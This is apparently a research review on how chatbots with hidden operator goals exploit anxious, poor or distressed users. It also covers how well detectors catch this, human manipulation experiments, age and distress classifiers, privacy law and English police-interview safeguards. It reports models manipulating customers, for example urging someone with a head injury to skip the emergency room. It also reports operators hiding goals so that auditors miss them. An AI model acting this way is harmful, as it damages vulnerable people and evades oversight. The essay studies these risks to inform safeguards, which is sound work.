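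The researchers wrote 540 such decisions in 12 areas, including health, housing and travel, and tested 15 models. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended on its own, then made the other option the operator's goal. They dropped the few decisions on which a model had no clear preference.

Each customer message contained either a statement of vulnerability or its opposite. For example, "Money is extremely tight for me right now" became "Money is not an issue for me right now", and the rest of the message stayed the same. The other three pairs of statements concerned anxiety, lack of knowledge and having nobody to talk to. Each model wrote two replies to each message under each of five versions of the operator's instructions, for a total of 619,600 replies.

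Two other language models judged whether each reply pushed the goal and whether it exploited the customer's statement. A reply counted as exploitative if it used the statement as a reason to accept the goal, decide immediately or stop asking other people. Sympathy alone did not count. Jiang and colleagues then calculated what statisticians call a difference-in-differences:

targeting effect = (*V*₁ − *V*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

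*V* is the percentage of exploitative replies to customers who state a vulnerability, and *C* is the percentage for customers who state the opposite. A subscript of 1 means the chatbot has the operator's goal, and 0 means it doesn't.

Suppose the sales goal raises the share of exploitative replies from 5% to 25% for anxious customers and from 4% to 16% for calm ones. The targeting effect is (25 − 5) − (16 − 4) = 8 percentage points. Subtracting the 5% removes what the chatbot would have told anxious customers anyway. Subtracting the increase for calm customers removes the chatbot's general tendency to turn whatever a customer mentions into a sales argument, such as telling a calm customer that they have plenty of time to enjoy the premium plan.

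### Which vulnerabilities chatbots exploit

The nine open models, which anyone can download, pushed the goal option in 13.9% of replies when they had no goal and 54.1% when they had one. These figures are averages over all customers, vulnerable or not. The table shows how much more the goal increased exploitation among vulnerable customers than among their counterparts, in percentage points.

| Customer's statement | Open models, goal only | Open models, told to hide the goal | Open models, scored on success | Closed models, goal only |
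|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very anxious | 6.7 | 0.4 | 11.6 | 8.7 |
| Short of money | 10.4 | 10.2 | 15.8 | 9.0 |
| Doesn't understand the subject | −3.4 | −0.7 | −8.4 | −6.8 |
| Has nobody to ask | 0.0 | −2.0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

The open models targeted different vulnerabilities depending on the kind of goal they had. When they were selling something costlier or faster, they targeted anxiety most (14.5 points). When the goal was to skip a precaution, they targeted money worries (12.7 points) and hardly targeted anxiety (1.7 points). We would expect this if chatbots use whichever argument is most convenient, since an anxious person may pay for relief and a poor one may welcome a saving.

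The result for lack of knowledge is less intuitive. The models may have found it easier to flatter customers who said they knew the subject, for example by telling them that an expert would see the value of the offer. For customers with nobody to ask, the zero means that the models exploited their situation about as often as they exploited other customers' mentions of family and friends. GPT-4.1-mini, for instance, exploited one such customer's isolation by saying that a $30-a-month support plan was like having a friendly expert available.

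Some of what the researchers count as exploitation could be relevant advice, particularly about money. A customer's budget, unlike panic, is a legitimate basis for deciding how much to spend. The no-goal comparison helps by subtracting the cases in which a model would have raised the customer's finances anyway. But the two human annotators who checked the labels agreed less about exploitation than about whether a reply pushed the goal (0.69 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

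Other cases are much clearer. Gemini-3.6-Flash, whose goal was to keep a customer with a head injury away from the emergency room, told them that they should sleep it off at home because they felt so overwhelmed. Another Gemini model encouraged a waiter who was short of money to stop a course of antibiotics early.

Twelve of the 15 models targeted users who were distressed or under financial strain, but a model can avoid doing this. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies, whatever its instructions. GPT-5.4-mini followed the operator's goal in 31.3% of replies, but did so less often with users under financial strain than with those who were financially comfortable. It advised a customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. Newer models are not always safer. Gemini-3.6-Flash, the newest Gemini model in the study, had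 targeting effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for financial strain.

### How well exploitation can be detected

An outside auditor would normally see the conversation but not the operator's instructions. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained small language models to recognise exploitation from the text alone. They tested these detectors on replies that pushed an option, half of which were exploitative. The best detectors classified 79% correctly from the reply alone and 83% when also given the customer's message. General-purpose models without this training averaged at most 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

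Detection is harder when exploitation is less common. In a mix of replies where 9.1% were exploitative, one of the best detectors caught 67% of the exploitative replies, and 65% of the replies it flagged were exploitative. Out of 1,000 replies, it would catch about 61 of the 91 exploitative ones and wrongly flag about 32 others. That accuracy may be good enough to choose conversations for a human to read, but not to punish an operator automatically.

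The detectors also missed more exploitation of vulnerable customers. In conversations with the open models, one detector missed 28.6% of exploitative replies to customers who said money was tight, compared with 10.4% of those to customers who said it wasn't. Jiang and colleagues suggest that comforting and exploitative sentences use many of the same words when a customer is in difficulty. The detectors also performed worse on a kind of vulnerability that was missing from their training.

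Establishing that the operator is responsible is even harder. When the operator told the chatbot to hide its goal, a detector trained on ordinary goals could barely distinguish pushes caused by the goal from pushes the model made by itself. Given one of each, it would correctly identify which was which 61% of the time for open models and 53% for closed ones. Training on several styles of instruction raised the figure for closed models to 84%, so the problem is partly a lack of suitable training examples. An operator who invents a new way to hide the goal would still have an advantage over the detector.

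### Different treatment without a hidden goal

Models can also treat people differently when no operator has given them a goal. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) tested 13 AI agents that chose flights, health insurance or graduate programmes for users. Eight systematically chose more expensive options for users they inferred to be wealthier, even though the requests were identical. Some continued to act on inferred wealth after the user asked for the cheapest option. The experiment shows that an agent may act on a personal characteristic nobody asked it to consider, although wealth is not a vulnerability and a similar inference could help protect a user who is short of money.

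Removing the information only partly solves the problem. Blocking financial details eliminated most of the difference, but blocking other details did not, and in the insurance task it increased the difference by up to 40%. The agents apparently relied more on the remaining signs of wealth, which could include emails unrelated to the task.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for differences related to mental health. They ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with signs of depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment (a lasting fear of abandonment). Each user also had one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting permission to do something risky. Another language model scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to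 10.

Simulated healthy adults with the same six aims received significantly less concerning replies. Scores were highest for psychosis and mania and lowest for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They also rose as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis.

This comparison is less precise than the one by Jiang and colleagues because the whole conversation differed, not just one sentence. A chatbot that encourages everyone would look harmless with a healthy user planning a holiday and dangerous with a manic user planning to spend their savings. The audit may therefore have found the same agreeable behaviour with different consequences. The researchers offer a similar explanation, arguing that ordinary support becomes harmful when it reinforces the process behind a person's symptoms, such as reassurance-seeking or unusual beliefs.

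The content of the user's messages affected the chatbots' replies. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the user's message before a concerning reply with a calmer version, the new reply was much less concerning. Replacing the chatbot's own concerning reply also made its later replies safer, and the benefit was still detectable five exchanges later.

The simulated users were trying to provoke failures, and each conversation stopped when they succeeded, so the scores do not measure how often chatbots harm patients. Despite these attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to the best possible (1.02). Newer models generally did better than older ones, except for Grok. Automated scores correlated only moderately with clinicians' ratings (0.49), though the clinicians agreed with each other slightly less (0.41). One of the lead researchers works for Microsoft, whose chatbot was not among the nine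 tested.

### How people respond to advisers with hidden objectives

Simulated users can show what a chatbot will write, but measuring how it affects people's beliefs and actions requires human participants. If a hidden goal leads a chatbot to try to exploit ten more anxious customers in every 100, anywhere from none to all ten of them might make a worse decision as a result.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with an adviser based on GPT-4o. Some chose products such as fitness trackers, and others considered how to handle emotional problems such as a quarrel with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A neutral version of the adviser tried to help, a second version had a hidden objective to promote one of the harmful options, and a third had the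 same objective and a list of manipulation tactics.

In the emotional decisions, people switched to a harmful option 12.8% of the time with the neutral adviser, 42.3% with the adviser that had a hidden objective, and 41.5% with the one that also had the list of tactics. In the financial decisions, they switched about 60% of the time with either manipulative adviser. The paper gives both 28.3% and 35.8% for the neutral adviser in the financial decisions, but the difference is large with either figure.

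A later version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the hidden objective multiplied the odds of preferring a harmful option by roughly five to eight. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) mistakenly reported this as choosing badly "five to eight times more often". An increase from 12.8% to 42.3%, for example, multiplies the odds by five but the percentage by only 3.3.

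Between 76% and 87% of people still found the manipulative advisers helpful, depending on the adviser and the type of decision. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm without special tactics. This slightly overstates the result, because they also told the adviser without the list to consider the weaknesses associated with each person's personality before choosing a strategy. The result does show that an operator needs little expertise in manipulation, since the model can work out an approach by itself.

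The study provides much less evidence about vulnerable people. To avoid causing distress, the researchers excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental health condition. All three advisers had the participant's personality profile, so the experiment can't show whether knowing it made manipulation more effective. People with lower self-esteem made somewhat more harmful financial choices, but the relationship was weak and one of many the researchers tested, and they did not report one for emotional decisions. Links with unemployment and trust in AI did not reach statistical significance.

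Expertise may offer little protection against manipulation by a chatbot. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026), Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues gave 225 physicians an AI assistant for cases in their own field. When the researchers secretly instructed the assistant to steer physicians toward harmful options, the rate of harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%, and clinical experience gave no clear protection. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation.

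In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found similar deference among 50 data analysts when both options were defensible. The analysts sided with their AI agent 86% of the time, although a coin flip had determined which option it favoured. Like the computer-crash experiments on false confession, these studies suggest that a strong enough situation affects most people, whatever their traits.

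But people do not always follow an AI they find convincing. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, yet their donations did not differ from those of people who received no advice, so ratings of an adviser are a poor substitute for measuring what people do. The donation decisions had real consequences, unlike the hypothetical choices in the study by Sabour and colleagues.

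### Why more manipulation may not mean more influence

How often a chatbot tries to manipulate people is a poor guide to its influence. Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and, in one condition, also told it to use manipulative cues such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained such a cue when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. Yet the two versions did not differ reliably in how much they changed people's beliefs or behaviour on those policies. Both changed beliefs more than a set of cards with one-sided arguments did.

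The additional cues may have made little difference because the model already had enough persuasive arguments. Some cues could also have backfired. People changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and changed more where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model might have turned to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

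The effect of manipulative cues also varied by subject. Explicitly instructing the chatbot to manipulate people made them more likely to strengthen an existing belief about investments, but more likely to switch sides on health supplements. Developers therefore can't assume that an effect measured in one area will be the same in another.

Jiang and colleagues found a 10.4-point increase in the exploitation of financial strain, but this doesn't show that bad decisions rose by the same amount. An appeal to fear that puts off the average participant might still work on someone who is already frightened, or might put that person off even more. Akbulut and colleagues left the targeting of vulnerable people to future research, so we can't tell from their averages which is more likely.

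## What a system would have to know about its users

Chatbots with a sales goal exploited customers who were anxious or short of money by using information those customers had given them. A chatbot would need the same information to give those customers extra protection. Many people would never volunteer it, so the system would have to ask or guess, and some of its guesses would be wrong.

### What users declare

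The simplest source of information about users is what they say about themselves. Claude's users must affirm that they are 18 or over when they open an account. ChatGPT accepts younger users, and according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 automatically gets a version with more protections. The accuracy of this information depends on people's honesty, and a 16-year-old who wants the adult version has a reason to lie.

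Chatbots rarely need to ask about health, because users bring it up. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users who had found a chatbot empathic. Most did not believe it could care about them, but its understanding and helpfulness led them to disclose highly sensitive information. They disclosed it to get help, which is different from agreeing to let a company classify them.

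A company can also ask users what they want to happen in a crisis, rather than asking for a diagnosis. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name a friend or relative. If automated monitoring and then human reviewers find a serious risk of self-harm, the friend or relative gets a short message without any details of the chat. The feature respects users' choices, but it can't help someone who didn't name a contact because they never expected a crisis.

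Operators sometimes know more about their users than the company that trained the model does. Anthropic tells developers that they are best placed to handle the risks of their own products because they control who uses those products. This is reasonable for a school or clinic, which has records of its users. An online shop probably learns more about a customer's mental state from the conversation than from its records.

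### Predicting age

OpenAI began predicting the age of ChatGPT users in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the inputs as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the person is active and how their use changes over time. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. The system uses these inputs to infer whether the user is probably under 18, and it defaults to the safer version when the result is uncertain. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age to an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie or an identity document.

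OpenAI calls the age predictions "not perfect" on the help page but gives no error rate. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases and that ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If the rate applied to all of them, 12 million would get the adult version. The figure doesn't show how often the system mistakes adults for minors. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, so an error rate of 1% among adults would affect about 9 million people. As TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* points out, these adults have to hand over more personal details to correct the system's mistake.

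In an outside test of OpenAI's ChatGPT in October 2026, testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* posed as teenagers on accounts registered to adults. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, writes that they sent about 1,000 messages over a week about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Eventually they told the chatbot repeatedly that they were 13. It acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts never switched to the teen version.

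The test can't provide an error rate because the testers were pretending to be 13. Signals such as the times they were active may have correctly suggested that they were adults. But a system meant to default to safety should react when a user repeatedly gives their age as 13. The stated age evidently reached the chatbot without changing the account's age category.

Researchers have also tried to detect minors from text alone. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, built a detector that has to support each classification with short quotations from the conversation and check whom each clue is about, since a mention of tomorrow's maths exam may come from a pupil or a pupil's mother. They tested it on 1,665 artificial Chinese dialogues in which nobody stated their age. It found 90% of the minors, and 94% of the speakers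 it labelled as minors were minors. Fifty adult volunteers were right 73% of the time on 40 of the dialogues, most of which were chosen for difficulty.

Half of the speakers in that test were minors, and the results imply that the detector mistook about 6% of the adults for minors. If 10% of a chatbot's users were minors, about 62% of the users the detector labeled as minors would be minors. The detector might do better with typical adults, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately included adults whose conversations resembled teenagers'. But it might do worse with real conversations, which are messier than artificial ones.

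How accurately a model can infer someone's age seems to depend a lot on the text it is given. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, used a classifier to find posts probably written by teenagers. About 95% of the posts the classifier selected were by teenagers, but it missed 26% of teenagers' posts. In *Aged to Perfection* (2025), models that sorted speakers of conversational English into age groups were at most about 73% accurate, and did little better than chance when given only features of individual words.

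Even perfect age prediction would be a rough guide to susceptibility, because plenty of adults are easier to influence than the average teenager.

### A suggestibility test as a screen

A company could measure susceptibility more directly by giving new users a version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, but no major chatbot company appears to do this.

Suppose a company tried it, and that scores among susceptible and non-susceptible users follow bell curves with equal spread. The research on false confessions gives Cohen's *d* of 0.33 in the laboratory and 1.09 in the field. To flag only 10% of non-susceptible users, the company would set the cut-off 1.28 standard deviations above their average. The share of susceptible users it would catch is:

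1 − Φ(1.28 − *d*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve below *x* standard deviations. The table gives the results for both values of *d*. The third row assumes that 5% of all users are susceptible.

| | *d* = 0.33 | *d* = 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random susceptible user outscores a random non-susceptible one | 59% | 78% |
| Susceptible users caught if the cut-off flags 10% of the others | 17% | 42% |
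| Flagged users who are susceptible | 8% | 18% |
| Non-susceptible users flagged if the cut-off drops far enough to catch 90% of susceptible ones | 83% | 58% |

With the laboratory figure, the screen would miss five in six susceptible users, and more than nine in ten of the people it flagged would not be susceptible. Even with the field figure, which is probably too high, it would miss more than half of susceptible users. To catch nearly all of them, the company would have to flag most of the users who aren't susceptible.

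A practical version of the screen would probably perform worse. The scale is less reliable online than face to face (0.43 against 0.77 for Yield 1). If this weakened the whole test to the same degree, a *d* of 1.09 would shrink to about 0.8, and the screen would catch 32% of susceptible users instead of 42%. People would also soon learn that the questions were misleading. Both values of *d* come from research on confessions, so the true *d* for influence by chatbots could be zero.

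### Signs of distress in one conversation

A system can look for signs of a passing state instead of a lasting trait. It needs only the text of the conversation to infer whether the user is currently in distress. On Claude's website, Anthropic uses a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including in fiction. When it detects them, a banner appears with helpline details. OpenAI (2025) described a router that sends the sensitive parts of a conversation to a different model meant to handle them better.

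These detectors have to find severe vulnerability, which appeared in only about one in 300 Claude conversations. If a hypothetical detector caught 90% of affected conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 99% of the others (its specificity), then in 30,000 conversations it would catch 90 of the 100 affected and raise false alarms in 299 of the other 29,900. Only 90 of its 389 alarms, or 23%, would be right.

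Real detectors have the same problem. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues studied Ash, an app designed for mental health support (*Beyond Simulations*, 2026). Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing the detector's verdicts and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. Nelson, Wong and colleagues tested a filter for mental health crises on 1,800 simulated messages and 794 from another collection (*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, 2025). The last column of the table shows how many alarms would be right if one in 300 cases were real.

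| Test | Share of real cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms that were right | At one in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash conversations (Stamatis and colleagues) | 1% | 100% | 99.2% | 55% | 28% |
| Simulated messages (Nelson and colleagues) | 50% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99% | 29% |
| Other collection (Nelson and colleagues) | 50% | 98.2% | 85.9% | 87% | 2% |

The filter's specificity fell by 13 percentage points on messages from a different source. At that lower specificity, 98% of the alarms would be false if one message in 300 were a real case, though the drop looks tolerable when half of the messages are. Ash detected all six cases, but a sample that small is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%. The lead researchers in both studies work for the company whose product they tested.

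The Ash study also suggests that a chatbot can protect people without a separate detector. In a wider audit of 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 involving suicide or self-harm that the app's safety classifier had missed. The chatbot itself had given crisis resources in 77 of them, because it responded to what the user wrote.

### Patterns across stored conversations

A system can detect some risks only by combining information from several conversations. A user might describe suicidal thoughts on Monday and ask on Thursday which medicines are dangerous together. Common Sense Media (2026) found that testers who had shown signs of suicidal thinking in one chat with Claude could still get detailed information about harmful substances in a new one.

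OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, the company's answer to this problem. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or violence toward others. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In the company's tests of difficult cases, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, but the publication doesn't give the earlier rates. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes about users who don't know the notes exist.

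Needing a long history can also make a system slow to react. The Youth AI Safety Institute received no parental alerts when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later said that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, but Fowler reports failures well after that period.

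In principle, stored conversations could reveal susceptibility better than any questionnaire. A system could count how often a user gives up a correct answer when the chatbot disputes it. One such event reveals little, but the evidence accumulates. If a single event measured the trait with a reliability of 0.1, then by the standard formula 20 events would reach:

(20 × 0.1) / (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 0.69

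That would be about as reliable as many personality questionnaires, and it would measure the behaviour that matters. But the system would need data on which answers were correct, and it would observe some users much more often than others.

### What mistakes cost

The accuracy a detector needs depends on what happens after an alarm. In the illustrative example, the detector raised 3.3 false alarms for every correct one. Acting on every alarm does more good than harm if the benefit to a person in distress is more than 3.3 times the harm to someone who isn't. A helpline banner easily meets this condition, since most people can ignore it. Locking an account or telling a teenager's parents may not, especially if the parents are the reason for the distress.

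*aipsy-judge* (2026), which presents a model that assesses how safely chatbots handle mental health, argues that detectors should lean toward false alarms because these lead only to "a second look" by a human. This makes sense for one conversation, but the illustrative detector would send reviewers about 13,000 of every million conversations, and in 10,000 of those a stranger would read the private messages of someone who was not in crisis. Nelson and colleagues also warn that reviewers who see too many false alarms may start to overlook real ones.

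A system that misjudges a user's age either leaves a teenager without protections or denies an adult access until they prove their age. Zhang and colleagues recommend against using their detector alone to trigger serious automatic action, and say users should be able to appeal. They treat deciding whether to estimate someone's age as a separate problem, because a single mention of school doesn't justify profiling a user.

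### People whom a detector misreads

Most detectors are better tested in some languages than others. Nelson and colleagues used only English messages, and Zhang and colleagues only Chinese dialogues, so neither study shows how well its detector would work in other languages. An adult who writes simple sentences in a second language could look like a child. Someone who expresses despair as headaches and tiredness, as is more common in some cultures, might not look distressed. A person may be active at unusual hours because they work nights, rather than because of their age or an illness.

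Questionnaire scores can also reflect language ability instead of suggestibility. For this reason, Hein and colleagues excluded 33 students from their online study who had not reported German as their first or second language. A chatbot company could hardly exclude such people from its service. It would need separate norms for each language, and it should check whether false alarms are more common in some groups than in others. Specificity could be 99% overall but only 95% in a small group, whose members would then get false alarms at five times the average rate.

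Some users hide their condition. One Ash user had invented a private code, with symbols for self-harm and colours for the level of risk. The app's safety classifier did not react when the user later wrote only in this code. Nelson and colleagues included slang in their simulated messages, but 91% of the crisis messages were explicit about the danger, so the filter's high sensitivity may not hold for less direct users. A system that tells parents or suspends accounts also gives users a reason to be less open, which could make the system less accurate over time.

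Other users may claim to be vulnerable when they are not. A novelist might describe a suicidal character in the first person, and an adult might pretend to be 15 to get ChatGPT's teen version, which has no ads. These false claims do little harm if the system responds with a banner or a more careful answer, but they matter more if it gives vulnerable users something valuable, such as refunds or access to a human.

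A user's state can also change within a conversation. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet may mention an hour later that they have lost their job and see no way forward. An assessment based on the first few messages would miss this, so the system has to keep checking, both for new signs of a crisis and for signs that one is over. Each check can produce an error. If a filter wrongly flags 0.8% of messages and its errors are independent, it will flag about 21% of harmless conversations with 30 user messages. The real figure would probably be lower, because the same harmless phrases tend to cause repeated errors.

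### Sensitive data and lists of targets

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The rule also covers information a company infers. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that information that indirectly reveals a person's sexual orientation gets the same protection as a direct statement of it. In 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even when it is only probable that the customer will take them. A note that a user is probably psychotic would therefore almost certainly count as health data, whether or not it was correct. Washington State's My Health My Data Act also covers health information that a company infers from other data, including with machine learning.

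Consent is an awkward basis for protecting people in a crisis. Someone who is manic may refuse because they feel better than ever, and consent from a person in severe distress may not mean much. The GDPR has an exception for protecting someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, which is hard to argue when the user is typing messages. A company could ask everyone in advance, but then it would have no permission to check the people who declined.

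A suggestibility score would be personal data, so the GDPR would restrict how companies collect and reuse it. But the stricter rules for health data, which cover diagnoses, might not apply, since a tendency to accept false premises is not an illness. Yet a fraudster would probably find the score more useful than a diagnosis of depression.

The main difficulty with storing a profile of users' susceptibility is that a list of the users who most need protection is also a list of those who are easiest to exploit. The operator could use it to decide who sees an expensive offer, a thief could sell it, and a detective who obtained it would know which suspects to pressure. The law can forbid these uses, but someone who ignores the law could still use the list.

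### Designs that store less

A system that assesses only the current conversation and then discards the result creates no such list. It can still show a helpline or answer more carefully, but users can escape the safeguard by opening a new chat, as they could in Common Sense Media's tests of Claude. Safety summaries are a compromise because they carry over a few facts about serious danger for a limited time instead of keeping a permanent score.

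Discarding the score protects privacy less if the company keeps the conversations, because anyone with access to a year of someone's messages could run a new detector on them and recreate the profile in minutes. To avoid having a list of targets, the company would also have to delete old conversations or encrypt them so that only the user can read them.

Processing on the user's own device could keep the detector's result from the operator. *aipsy-judge* reports that its fully local version detects 92% of crises, so a detector does not have to send conversations to an outside company, though it may need a more powerful computer than a phone. If the chatbot runs on the operator's servers, the operator still receives the messages and can make its own inferences. Local processing fully protects users only if the whole chatbot runs on the device, and then nobody else can step in when the detector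 finds an emergency.

Age checks show another way to limit what a company learns about its users. Persona, which runs the checks for OpenAI, doesn't see users' conversations. It deletes the selfie or identity document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimate of the user's age. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age predictions on their account, so the user reveals more once and OpenAI infers less from then on. This approach wouldn't work for susceptibility to influence, because no document could show that someone is hard to mislead in the way that an identity document shows their age.

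Storing less data also makes it harder to find a system's mistakes. Stamatis and colleagues needed the company's stored conversations to count the cases that Ash's classifier had missed. A company could keep a small random sample of conversations for such audits, with names removed, and delete the sample after the review. The clinicians found only six real cases in 600 conversations, so even a careful audit of that size would provide little evidence of how well the system protects a particular group, such as teenagers or people who write in a second language.

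## Whether safeguards should differ by vulnerability

A company that can't reliably tell which users are vulnerable could protect all of them in the same way. Such universal safeguards need no information about the user, unlike differentiated safeguards, which depend on what the system knows or infers. Police in England and Wales have worked under both universal and differentiated rules since 1986.

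### Police questioning in England and Wales

The rules grew out of a 1970s case in which a court convicted three innocent young people over the killing of Maxwell Confait in London. As Gudjonsson recounts, the case led to a royal commission and then to the Police and Criminal Evidence Act (PACE), whose codes of practice took effect in January 1986.

Most of the current code on questioning, *PACE Code C 2023 (accessible)* (2023), applies to every suspect. Officers may not use oppression to get answers. Unless the suspect asks directly, officers may not indicate what the police will do if the suspect talks or stays silent, which rules out many hints of leniency. Detainees normally get at least eight hours of uninterrupted rest in any 24, and a short break about every two hours during questioning. Officers must record interviews under the rules in *PACE Codes E and F 2018* (2018). Kassin and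 colleagues list England among the countries that ban false evidence in interrogations. An officer can follow all these rules without knowing anything about the suspect's personality.

Children and vulnerable adults also get an appropriate adult, who may be a parent, a carer, a social worker or someone else independent of the police. Appropriate adults advise the suspect, help with communication and check that the officers behave properly. They may help a suspect understand a question but may not answer it. Except in urgent cases, the police can't interview these suspects without one, even if the suspect wants to go ahead. Suspects can, however, decline legal advice. English law therefore combines protections for all suspects, extra protections for vulnerable suspects and protections that suspects can choose whether to use.

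Code C's definition of vulnerability includes suggestibility and compliance. It covers people who seem particularly prone to accept suggestions without realising it, and people who readily agree to proposals "without any protest or question". The definition refers to a mental health condition or disorder, but the guidance notes add that a person without a known condition may still be vulnerable. Officers are expected to wait for some temporary states to pass. They can't normally interview someone who is too drunk to follow the questions, and they should reassess the person's vulnerability once they are sober.

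### Vulnerable adults whom the police miss

An officer who has any reason to suspect that someone is vulnerable must treat them as vulnerable unless clear evidence shows otherwise. In practice, officers overlook many people. Cardiff University's *Vulnerable adults in police custody missing out on vital support, research shows* (2020) describes an analysis of police data from 2018/19, in which officers recorded a need for an appropriate adult in only 6.2% of adult detentions. Clinical interviews had found a mental disorder in 39% of adults in custody. When voluntary interviews are included, officers recorded the need in 57,000 of a possible 384,000 cases, so they may have missed up to 327,000. The number missed is probably lower, because not everyone with a mental disorder has the difficulties that Code C describes.

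More recent figures are somewhat better. According to the Home Office's *Police custody and pre-charge bail, year ending March 2025* (2026), officers recorded about 10% of adult detainees as vulnerable. They called an appropriate adult for 87% of them, and one attended for 81%, although the two figures come from different groups of police forces. Neither figure includes vulnerable people whom nobody identified as vulnerable. If 39% of adult detainees still have a mental disorder and all of them qualify for an appropriate adult, only about one in five gets one.

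Recognising that someone is vulnerable doesn't guarantee them help. Cardiff University reports that, among people whom health staff in police stations had identified as having mental health problems, learning disabilities or other vulnerabilities, four out of five had no appropriate adult. Protection may also depend on where the interview happens. Bath (2023) found that police recorded a need for an appropriate adult in 4.8% of voluntary interviews with adults in 2022/23, about half the rate in custody.

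The police do better with children, calling an appropriate adult in 96% of detentions. Age is easier to establish than suggestibility, and officers must treat anyone who appears to be under 18 as a child unless clear evidence shows otherwise. These results suggest that vulnerable chatbot users will be hard to identify, because a custody officer meets the suspect in person and can consult relatives, health staff and police records, while most chatbots have only the user's account and messages.

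Kassin and colleagues recommend full video recording for all suspects, limits on the length of detention and questioning, and a ban on false evidence. Young and vulnerable suspects would also have a defence lawyer present during the interrogation, and an appropriate adult where required.

Since 2021, ten American states have banned police from lying to minors but not to adults. Kassin and colleagues say this doesn't go far enough, because false evidence also leads adults to confess. The computer-crash experiment supports them, since every student who typed fast and faced a false witness signed the confession, including the adults.

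### Limiting what the chatbot may do

Universal safeguards restrict whoever is trying to influence people, so they don't require anyone to identify who is vulnerable. They also protect people who are vulnerable only briefly.

Restricting the influencer can work without impeding legitimate business. Kassin and colleagues describe an experiment in which 61 police investigators questioned people about a staged crime. Investigators who knew a camera was running were less likely to play down the offence to get a confession. In another study, of 122 real suspects, those who knew they were being recorded talked as much and were as likely to confess as those who did not know.

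The best evidence on chatbots comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a revised and fuller account of the four experiments mentioned earlier. A chatbot argued for or against a conspiracy theory, and 3,996 Americans took part in total. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

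| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

A simple instruction to be accurate cut the chatbot's power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and did not reliably reduce its power to debunk them. The standard version's safeguards had made little difference. The researchers recruited people separately for each experiment, so the comparison is less secure than a single randomised trial, but the participants were similar and the difference is large.

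With the instruction, the chatbot did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points on average. In the other 85%, it argued for the theory but was only about 64% as persuasive as the standard version. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop in persuasiveness largely to the conversations in which the chatbot didn't comply, but their figures imply that weaker arguments in the rest accounted for slightly more than half of it.

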